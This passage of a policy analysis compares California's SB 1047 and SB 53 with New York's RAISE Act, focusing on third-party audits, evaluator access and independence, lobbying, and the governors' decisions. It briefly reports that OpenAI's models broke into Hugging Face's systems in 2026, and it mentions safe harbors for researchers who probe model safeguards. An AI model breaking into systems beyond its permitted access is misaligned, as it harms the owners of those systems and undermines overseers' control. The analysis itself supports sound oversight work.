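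In the new text, "deploy" now means only making a model available to others, so a company's internal use of a model does not require a release report. In New York, the company instead sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The rewrite removed both the ban and the wording that had most weakened it, the three-part test for attacks by other people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both enacted laws use a broader standard for the developer's contribution to a harm. The idea behind the ban remains only in the act's opening findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That sentence explains the legislature's purpose and does not impose a duty.

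The new text still bars a company from developing, releasing or operating a model only if the company has not filed a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the rewrite, requires a company to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. The company must also pay a share of the new state office's costs, a charge that MultiState did not find in California's law.

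This is a registration rule, so a company must file even if its model is harmless. The office can ask for more than ownership and contact details, and it can adopt further reporting requirements, but the act gives it no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that has filed and paid can therefore release a model that its own tests found capable of helping to kill thousands of people, unless its framework rules that out.

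## Mandatory independent audits

California and New York both require the largest AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but neither state requires anyone outside the companies to check that they do. SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit.

Audits matter for laws like these because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept its promises. Suppose a developer's framework promises a month of testing before each release, and the developer skips it. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million, but only after finding out, probably from an employee or after an accident. If the attorney general discovers one in ten such lapses, the expected fine for skipping the tests is at most $100,000. A yearly audit would make discovery more likely, which would make the same fine a stronger deterrent.

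### Checking the plan or testing the model

People use "audit" to mean either a compliance audit or an evaluation. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks what a company did against a written rule, which may be a law or the company's own plan. In an evaluation, testers measure how dangerous a model is, for example by trying to get it to help make a pathogen or break into a network.

Suppose a framework states that biologists will test every new model, and that the company will hold back any model that gives a novice serious help with a weapon. A compliance auditor would read the test records, interview the biologists and check whether their results reached the person who approved the release. An evaluator would run new tests. If the company's own tests were too easy, an evaluator might notice, but a compliance auditor could still accurately report that the company had kept its promises.

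SB 53 would have required only a compliance audit. The clause appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the July hearing. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety plan over the past year and listed any parts of the plan too unclear to check. Listing the unclear parts would have discouraged companies from promising only "appropriate" testing, but a company that followed a clear, very weak plan would have passed.

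Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's own requirements, including its duty of reasonable care. The auditor would therefore have had to judge, to some extent, whether the company's precautions were good enough. That is closer to an evaluation, although the auditor could still have relied on the company's test results.

| | SB 1047 (committee version, June 2024) | SB 1047 (as passed) | SB 53 (July 2025) |
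|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the bill | Compliance with the bill, including reasonable care | Compliance with the developer's own plan, and the plan's clarity |
| When | Before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2026 | Yearly, from 2030 |
| State control of auditors | Accreditation by the Frontier Model Division | Binding rules from the Government Operations Agency | Fines of up to $10,000 |
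| What comes out | A certificate of compliance | A redacted public report; the full report for the attorney general on request | A summary for the attorney general; anonymized public totals |

### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

Both SB 1047 as passed and SB 53 had developers hire their own auditors, which in practice means choosing and paying them. SB 53 called for an "independent third-party auditor" but did not define independence, so a firm that also sold safety advice to the developer might have qualified. The audit team had to include at least one expert each in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include frontier models.

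The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, plus any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. These materials would have included test records and internal versions of published documents. It is less clear whether the auditor could have insisted on using the model itself, since checking compliance with a plan might not require it.

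The full report would have stayed with the developer, which had to keep it for five years. The auditor had to send a high-level summary directly to the attorney general within 30 days of finishing, so a company could not withhold a bad result. The attorney general could share the summary with the governor, the Legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but the bill exempted the summary from California's public records law.

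The public would have seen only anonymized, aggregated results in the attorney general's yearly report. With so few companies covered, readers might have learned that one developer had broken its plan but not which one, so customers could hardly have acted on the information. The public would have learned much more from the redacted reports that SB 1047 required.

SB 53 would have prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting a material fact. The maximum fine was $10,000, which is probably a small fraction of what a large developer would pay for an audit. An auditor's main incentive to be honest would have had to be its reputation.

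### From a release certificate to a yearly check

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to SB 1047 at its June 2024 hearing. In the version described in the committee's *SB 1047* (2024), starting in January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the planned Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a model.

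That would have been a much stronger rule than a yearly audit, because an auditor could have held up a release by refusing to sign. No official would have approved individual models, but a developer would have needed permission from a private firm that needed permission from the state. Opponents would therefore have had some reason to call the rule a licence.

As passed, the bill required a yearly audit instead of the certificate, starting in January 2026, two years earlier than the committee had proposed.

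A yearly audit cannot stop a release the way a certificate can. If a company skipped its tests in February and the auditor arrived the following January, the model might already have been public for most of a year. Still, knowing that an auditor would eventually read the records might persuade a company to run the tests.

### Added in July, gone by September

When the committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, its staff compared a company assessing itself to a student grading their own exam, and argued that the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification". They also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before requiring audits.

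The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about seven weeks. An Assembly floor analysis of the 5 September text, *SB 53* (2025), lists the omission but gives no reason for it, and no public record identifies who in the negotiations wanted the requirement removed.

The letters from the trade associations and Anthropic are not evidence that the companies objected to the audit clause, though the companies may well have objected in private. The trade associations wrote to Wiener on 12 July, before the committee published the clause. They wrote again in September, after the clause was removed, and the part of that letter reprinted in the floor analysis does not mention audits. Anthropic's letter of support does not mention them either.

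Wiener's bill also lost some disclosure requirements for outside testing that companies arrange voluntarily. The July text required a developer to publish how much access it gave outside assessors before release, and for how long. The developer also had to disclose whether the assessors were independent and whether it had restricted their work or what they could say about it. The *SB 53* floor analysis describes a simpler duty to report whether the developer used third parties. Without the omitted details, readers cannot easily tell a thorough outside test from a superficial one.

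### New York's last revision

The RAISE Act no longer required audits when New York's legislature passed it, as the New York State Senate's print S6953-B confirms. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the passed bill would have required a large developer to review its safety plan every year to account for changes in its models and in industry practice. The developer would have done this review itself.

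Like Cooley's note, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) contradicts the final print. Published two weeks after Hochul signed the bill, it states that the signed act required yearly independent audits and that nobody had explained whether the agreed amendments would keep them. It also says the act protects whistleblowers, which the final print does not do, so the article probably relies on an earlier print.

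The rewritten act from the New York State Senate identifies the text it repeals as S6953-B and its Assembly counterpart, so that version became law. Lawmakers had already dropped the audits from it, so Hochul cannot have negotiated them away. This explains why City & State New York did not mention the audits in its account of what the governor cut. The action history on PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, gives no reason why lawmakers dropped them.

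The rewritten act requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A developer could probably comply by describing a very small role for those third parties.

### What the Working Group recommended

The California committee presented its audit clause as a way to carry out the advice of Newsom's Working Group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which contains that advice, called outside risk assessment "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand such a fast-changing technology. But it did not recommend a yearly audit requirement and took no position on any bill.

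Their case rests on three advantages of outside evaluators. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds, so they may notice dangers that a developer's staff would miss. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues contrast outside evaluators with contractors, whom they call second parties. By that definition, the auditor in SB 53 would have been a second party, since the developer would have hired it. A single firm reading compliance records would also have lacked the numbers and varied backgrounds of outside evaluators.

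The report's most specific proposal on outside testing was a safe harbor, which would legally protect researchers who test models in the public interest. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access to the model or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection like that given to software security researchers. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted better ways to warn everyone affected by a flaw, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

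Even the July version of SB 53 had no safe harbor. The closest provision barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from reporting dangers or violations to the authorities. It would have helped people working for the company, but not a researcher testing a public model without permission.

Both the Working Group and the committee relied on the history of the oil industry. From the 1960s on, oil companies' own research predicted global warming while the companies emphasized uncertainty in public. The Working Group concluded that outside assessment could have given policymakers better evidence. The committee went further and claimed that audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. But an audit like the one in SB 53 would have checked whether an oil company followed its own procedures. The auditor would have had no duty to check whether the company's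 product was warming the planet, so the example supports independent evaluation much better than it supports compliance audits.

Still, the committee had some basis for citing the report. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that disclosure is often insufficient without verification, and listed third-party auditing among the lessons from their historical cases. They also suggested that a certified outside auditor might be the right person to see information that a company should not publish. Removing the audits conflicted with the report's general emphasis on verification but not with any specific proposal in it.

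### Too few auditors

The most common objection to mandatory audits was that there were not enough people to do them. The Working Group received more than 60 responses to a draft of its report in March 2025. Some warned that outside evaluation was an immature field without standards or a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The California committee had heard similar concerns about three other bills on AI auditing, two of them by its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

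The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection favored waiting until 2030 to require audits, so that the market would have four years to develop after the law took effect. It also argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when ordinary demand does not. This is reasonable, because few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, and a legal deadline gives them a reason to start.

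SB 53 would also have needed few auditors. Five companies met the enacted law's revenue test, and the July version's lower threshold of $100 million might have added more. Even if ten companies were covered and each audit occupied ten people for a year, a hundred people could do the work. Many of them could come from firms that already audit companies' compliance with other laws, as long as each team had someone who understood AI safety.

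The objection was much stronger against SB 1047. Newsom had to decide on that bill at the end of September 2024, fifteen months before its audits were due to start. Auditors would also have had to judge whether each company was taking reasonable care, which requires more knowledge of frontier models than checking a plan does.

More recent work suggests that the shortage is real but affects some kinds of audit more than others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff and contractors. People in the two groups often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways, so an evaluator may miss the same things as the company. No established body certifies evaluators, either.

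Kalkar and Chowdhury work for organizations concerned with AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth, which makes their frankness about its weaknesses more convincing. But they want evaluators to study how AI products affect people in workplaces and public services, as well as the catastrophic risks of frontier models. That requires a much larger and more varied workforce than SB 53's audits would have.

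In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. These arrangements make it harder to argue that nobody can do this work. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, two years before SB 53's would have, and will show whether there are enough auditors.

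### No agreed standards

Evaluators do not yet have reliable methods for answering many questions about what a model can do. A model might fail a test because it lacks a dangerous skill or because the testers did not know how to elicit it. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. If a law made a release depend on such a conclusion, a company could fairly complain that the result was partly luck.

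This objection is weaker against a compliance audit, which measures a company against its own plan. If the plan promises a test by outside biologists, the auditor needs to establish whether the test happened, which doesn't require a settled science of AI evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, also provides some general guidance by setting requirements for bodies that audit and certify how organizations manage AI.

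Kalkar and colleagues recommend introducing requirements in stages. The state would first check what it can already verify about evaluators, such as their expertise, quality controls and conflicts of interest. It would require particular test methods only after researchers had shown that they work, and evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists. California could have done this with SB 53 by starting with compliance audits and adding evaluations later.

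Anthropic raised a related problem with SB 1047 in its August 2024 letter to Newsom. The amended bill allowed the Government Operations Agency to give developers only advisory guidance, but the agency's requirements for auditors would have been binding. Rules for auditors can easily become rules for developers, because a company that knows its auditor must look for a particular test will probably run that test, whether or not it is useful.

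Anthropic was also uneasy that auditors would measure compliance with the duty of reasonable care, which courts usually judge. But it did not expect the audit rules to lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, and it noted that developers would not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations. It thought the system could produce clear standards and a good auditing industry if the state ran it well. Elsewhere in the letter, it named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

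The SB 53 audit clause avoided both of Anthropic's concerns, since it gave no agency the power to write rules for auditors and did not mention reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed the bill only after the audit requirement was removed, so it is unclear from the endorsement whether the company would have accepted it.

### Trade secrets and access

An auditor has to see information that companies hide from competitors and attackers. In their July 2025 letter, the trade associations complained that publishing detailed cybersecurity practices would be like a bank putting the locations of its security cameras online. This is a good objection to publication, but it also supports audits, because an auditor can check a company's security practices without revealing them. An auditor with access to the full documents could also have told the attorney general whether a company was following the redacted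 parts of its framework.

Ordinary measures can protect confidential information. Kalkar and colleagues suggest enforceable secrecy agreements, security checks on evaluators, and controlled environments that limit what evaluators can copy. Under their proposal, the company and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full findings, and the public would receive a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. SB 53 protected companies more than this proposal would, because it kept each company's result from the public.

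The greater danger may be that auditors see too little. Developers have reportedly given outside evaluators very little time and restricted what they could learn about the models. A legal right of access would help but may not be enough. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on a contractor for its data, failed to give the state's auditors credible and complete information about an automated system. They propose a neutral arbitrator for disputes over access. They also want evaluators to be able to report insufficient evidence, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it.

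SB 53 had no special procedure for disputes over auditors' access to materials. A developer that refused to hand over necessary materials would have broken the law, but enforcement would have depended on the auditor being willing to report its own client.

### Paying the auditor

The most serious weakness in the audit clauses may be a conflict of interest. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one the next year. Opponents of the bills said little about this in public. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the result. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on those ratings lost heavily.

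The comparison with credit rating agencies is inexact. A rating is a forecast, so an agency can tilt it in a client's favor without saying anything plainly false. Whether a company ran a promised test is a question of fact, so an auditor who deliberately misreported it would be taking a bigger risk. But the SB 53 auditor would also have had to decide whether compliance was "substantial" and whether a plan was clear enough to check, and those judgments leave plenty of room to favor a client.

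Kalkar and colleagues would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with a separate administrator choosing the evaluator for each company. Public companies in the United States already pay similar fees to support the board that oversees their financial auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. The proposal would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company or has a close relative who does.

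The California clause had none of these safeguards, so the audits could have become a formality. But the first audit was not due until 2030, so the legislature would have had several sessions to add the safeguards while keeping the audits.

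## Whether California's governor would have signed a stronger bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had all four provisions, and signed SB 53, which had none of them. He never had to decide on a bill in between, such as SB 53 with its audits still in place. Nobody can be sure whether he would have signed one, but his own messages, the lobbying and the timing of the amendments provide some evidence.

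### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticized SB 1047 for covering models based on the computing power and money used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI's abilities and risks were developing.

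The complaint about size is a reason to cover more models, while the complaint about use is a reason to cover fewer situations. Both could be right if training cost is a poor measure of risk. But the complaint about use makes more sense for a law on hiring software or medical records than for one on weapons of mass destruction, because someone can ask an ordinary chatbot at home for help making a nerve agent.

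In his veto message, Newsom did not mention audits, the shutdown duty, the release ban, the fines or the attorney general's power to sue. Parts of the message read like support for binding rules. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Newsom's silence on the individual provisions does not imply that he approved of them. He rejected the bill's scope, so he did not need to go through its duties one by one, and "stringent standards" could refer to any of them. Earlier that month, he had told a technology conference that SB 1047 would have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. He was objecting to the burden on companies, and each of the four provisions added to it.

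If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly over its scope, he would have had nearly as much reason to veto SB 53, which he signed. SB 53's main duties still apply only to the largest models, and now only to the largest companies, regardless of where people use the models. Between the two bills, the duties became much lighter and his expert panel supplied the evidence he had asked for. One of those changes, or a change in the politics, probably mattered more to him than the scope did.

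### The lobbying over SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Nobel laureates and Hollywood actors also backed the bill, Transformer reports. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered their opposition.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was among those who wrote to Newsom asking for a veto. Its letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), argued that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work and would discourage small businesses from using open models. It cited two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had criticized the bill. Newsom accepted a version of the argument that the bill was premature, but not the argument about duplicating federal work. He wrote that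 he disagreed with people who saw no role for California, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Zvi, on the blog thezvi, thought it plausible that Newsom had made a political calculation under heavy lobbying, and did not believe that he had found the bill too narrow. Newsom later signed a bill with much the same scope, which supports that view but does not show which provisions the lobbying had turned him against.

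### The Working Group's task

Newsom announced his expert panel when he vetoed SB 1047. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he asked the experts to help California "develop workable guardrails" and to focus on a "science-based trajectory analysis". This was almost exactly what he had just said the bill lacked. He also ordered state agencies to expand their own assessments of catastrophic risks. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the panel with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

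After the panel reported in June 2025, Newsom could not easily say that a bill following its advice lacked evidence. This gave Wiener a good reason to present SB 53 as carrying out the report. The panel's main subjects, such as transparency and outside evaluation, overlapped with SB 1047, but the report had no serious discussion of liability, as an article in Transformer notes. The same article goes too far in finding it ironic that the recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed". Wiener could cite the report to support audits, at least in general terms, but not a new duty of care.

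### What companies asked for in 2025

SB 53 had far fewer registered opponents than SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed six opponents of SB 53 in July 2025 and nine in September, and four of the nine were willing to drop their opposition if the bill was amended.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups sent Wiener a detailed list of requests on 12 July. They wanted the bill to remove the attorney general's power to redefine which companies it covered, and to let companies publish less detail about their safety plans. They asked that the bill accept model cards, the summaries that developers already publish with their models, in place of a new transparency report. They also wanted a false statement to count as a violation only if the company made it intentionally or recklessly. To support their case, they quoted Newsom's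 veto message and the Working Group's report.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and to exempt smaller developers. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer.

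Lehane did not mention SB 53 or audits by name. But the bill contained the audit requirement when he wrote, and a company the state treated as compliant would presumably have avoided the audits as well as the bill's other requirements. He also argued that national bodies could carry out safety reviews and tests "that a state simply cannot do". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted by Transformer, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to reduce the number of bills.

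OpenAI got only a small part of what it wanted. The final bill allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept federal rules in place of California's incident reports, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict. The committee's July summary of the bill does not include this option, so Wiener probably added it during the later negotiations.

Google took no public position on SB 53. Meta launched a political fund, Meta California, to discourage AI regulation. At the September hearing, transcribed by CalMatters, Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had not taken a position on the bill, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. According to Transformer, the industry mostly made its complaints in Wiener's office, so the published letters do not fully show what companies wanted.

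Anthropic was more cooperative. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the company had provided technical assistance. But Anthropic was not on the committee's list of supporters in July, and it endorsed the bill only after the cuts.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, before Newsom signed it. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity. The chief executive of an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

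### Thirteen changes and who wanted them

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways SB 53 had become narrower since July. The table grades the public evidence of who wanted each change. "Documented" means a participant or a news report identifies who asked for the change. "Inferred" means someone had asked for something similar in a letter published before the change, and "unknown" means there is no evidence of either kind.

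| Change | Closest earlier request | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits removed | None that mentions audits | Unknown |
| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | Industry, according to press reports | Documented in part |
| Models below the computing threshold excluded | Trade groups: focus on the most advanced models | Inferred |
| Attorney general can no longer redefine who is covered | Trade groups: no "unchecked authority" | Inferred |
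| Definitions narrowed and merged | Trade groups: unify three overlapping terms | Inferred |
| Exemptions for public information, lawful federal activity and lost share value | Trade groups: exclude public information | Inferred in part |
| Simpler disclosures, with a lighter report for smaller companies | Trade groups: require only summaries | Inferred |
| Some incidents reportable only if they cause harm | Trade groups: remove vague triggers | Inferred |
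| Reasonable statements made in good faith no longer count as false | Trade groups: require intent or recklessness | Inferred |
| Maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | None | Unknown |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Trade groups: do not define contractors as employees | Inferred |
| Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models | None | Unknown |
| Risk assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence | Trade groups: publish less, for security reasons | Inferred |

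The trade groups had asked in writing for something like most of these changes, but there is no such request for the two that matter most here, removing the audits and lowering the fine. Timing may explain this, because the July letter came before the committee added either the audits or the $10 million figure.

Even a close match does not prove that a trade group was responsible. The governor's staff may have wanted the same thing, or Wiener may have found the argument convincing. In the case of contractors, the trade groups feared that defining them as employees would cause legal confusion elsewhere, and suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both. That would have kept contractors protected, but the final bill protects only employees. Either someone else asked for more, or the drafters went further than the trade groups' letter had.

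Companies did not get everything they wanted. The July amendments would have given companies 30 days to correct minor, unknowing violations before they could be fined. Trade groups wanted at least 60 days, but the final law has no grace period. It also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year.

The lighter report for smaller companies reduced what frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million have to disclose. But it also requires those below $100 million, which the July version did not cover, to publish some basic information. This may be why Adam Billen of Encode described the change at the September hearing as an additional transparency requirement, while the committee counted it as narrowing the bill.

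The July changes are much easier to trace than those made in August and September, for which no comparable account exists. At a hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, questioned why a catastrophe had to involve more than a hundred victims, and the committee's published amendments lowered the number to fifty.

### When the audits were removed

Several people have confirmed that the governor's office helped shape the final bill. Mebust said the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, said her group had worked with Wiener and Newsom,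 according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The timing makes it less certain that Newsom's staff demanded the removal of the audits. Transformer's article, which carries a correction dated 5 September, reports that amendments made "last Friday" removed the audit requirement. That was 29 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill. The higher revenue threshold dates from the same day.

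At the September hearing, Wiener said that his talks with "stakeholders including the administration" had led to amendments "on the floor", which comes after the Appropriations Committee. Billen credited negotiations with the administration for the "most recent final round" of amendments. Both descriptions fit the changes of 5 September better than those of 29 August. Mebust's account seems to cover both rounds, but he did not say what anyone had asked for. The governor's office may have wanted the audits removed, but Wiener, Billen and Mebust did not say so in these statements.

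Cost to the state is a poor explanation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeats the Appropriations Committee's estimates that the narrowed bill would cost the Office of Emergency Services perhaps a few million dollars a year and the Department of Technology hundreds of thousands. Companies would have paid for the audits, and the attorney general would have had only a handful of summaries to handle each year.

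### Would Newsom have vetoed the audits?

The Legislature would almost certainly have passed SB 53 with the audits in it. It had already passed SB 1047, whose audits were stricter and would have started four years earlier. No member of the privacy committee voted against SB 53 in July, when the committee added the audits. In the final Assembly vote, SB 53 won at least 57 votes and needed only 41. If Wiener gave up the audits to save the bill, he was probably worried about the Appropriations Committee or the governor.

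California's legislators almost never override a governor's veto, although SB 53 passed both houses with more than the two-thirds majority an override requires. Some of the Democrats who voted for SB 53 would probably not have voted to override a governor of their own party to save a stricter version.

The best reason to expect a veto is that Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047. That bill had so many other provisions, though, that its veto is little evidence of how he would have treated audits alone. Newsom also had political and economic reasons to avoid a fight with the industry. Jim Steyer, who founded the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said Newsom "needs money from the tech industry." Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a state watchdog, the Little Hoover Commission, reported that the industry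 could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though large companies had spent millions on a last attempt to stop it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Five days before he signed, he said of an AI bill on his desk, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." His office would not confirm which bill he meant, Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025) reports, but SB 53 fits the description.

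The audits would also have been easy for him to accept. They would have started in 2030, three years after the end of his term, and applied to only a few companies. He could have defended them by pointing to his own panel, which had emphasized verification. But he did not always follow the panel's advice. It had warned against using developers' size to decide which ones to cover, and he signed a bill that does so.

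In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the Working Group's report a "roadmap" and praised the "high bar established by SB 53". His main reservation was that businesses should not face conflicting state and federal rules. He did not mention audits or say that a stricter bill would have been unacceptable, but a governor praising a bill has little reason to discuss what it leaves out. The Working Group's three leaders said in his press release that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. They may have chosen those words because the law did not go as far as they wanted, or just to be polite.

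Newsom would probably have signed SB 53 with the audits included. The evidence for this is thin, and Wiener had even less of it when he had to decide whether to keep them. Around the start of September, after the audits had been removed, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75 per cent confident that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of the month. Even a sympathetic observer therefore thought Newsom might veto the lighter version.

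Suppose Wiener agreed with Ball's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of a law without the audits, and thought that keeping them would reduce the chance to 60 per cent. Keeping them would then have made sense only if he considered a law with audits at least 25 per cent more valuable than one without (0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25). If he thought the audits would reduce the chance to 70 per cent instead, the threshold would have been about 7 per cent. A sponsor who had already lost one bill might reasonably have given up the audits even if nobody in the governor's office had threatened a veto.

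The risk of a veto varied among the other provisions. Newsom would probably have signed a bill with a $10 million maximum fine, since he had called for severe consequences and the fine would have been small for companies of this size. The July requirement to disclose whether a company could shut down its models was even less likely to provoke a veto. A duty of care enforced by the attorney general, or a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, would have been much harder for him to accept. Both were central to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier, and he could not easily have used the Working Group's report to explain why he had changed his mind.

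## Whether New York's governor would have signed the act as passed

Newsom never had to decide on a bill with only some of the four provisions, but Hochul did. The RAISE Act that reached her had two of them, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and heavy fines backed by court orders. She signed it only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace it with a text that had neither. She clearly disliked the act as passed, but she might not have vetoed it if the legislature had refused to change it.

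### Six months of waiting

Both houses passed the act on 12 June 2025. The legislature delivered it to Hochul 180 days later, on 9 December, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a copy of the official action history. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that a New York governor chooses when to ask for a passed bill.

At first, trade groups asked Hochul for a veto. Hedger (2025) wrote to her on 17 June for NetChoice, an association of technology companies, in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. He argued that the act would punish developers for what criminals did with their models, and that nobody could predict what a court would consider an "unreasonable risk". He also argued that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of harm was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, though this objection applies to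 almost any disclosure law.

CCIA (2025) asked for a veto on the same day. One of its objections was that the act would eliminate legal protections that developers use to manage their responsibility for other people's actions. The bill introduced in March voided contracts that shifted liability to a model's users, but the version that passed did not, so CCIA may have been reading an older version. A day later, Tech:NYC (2025) warned that the act and several other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI".

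None of these groups could have asked Hochul in June to copy SB 53's disclosure rules, because Wiener did not add them until July. The requests began to change after Newsom signed SB 53 in September. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October that insiders thought an outright veto unlikely, but worried that Hochul would weaken the act. In November, some groups were still pressing her to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that by December, AI companies and startups were urging her to bring it closer to SB 53.

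### Ten days in December

On the day the act reached her, Hochul sent the legislature a copy with the whole text crossed out and replaced, almost word for word, with that of California's SB 53. Bloomberg Government reporters saw the proposal, and their article *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirms that it closely mirrored the California law.

Hochul had ten days to act, not counting Sundays. One of Lapowsky's sources described her message as "Take it or leave it". City & State New York reports that the two sides seemed to reach a stalemate, with Hochul treating the proposal as her best offer and legislators unable to accept it. But they made a deal the following week, and she signed the act on 19 December, a day before the deadline.

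| | Act as passed (June 2025) | Hochul's opening offer | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the computing power cost over $5 million | No special coverage | No special coverage |
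| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must a company report an incident it only has reason to believe occurred? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety plan | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | The developer's general approach | How the developer "handles" each risk, "in detail" |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
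| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | No public account | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

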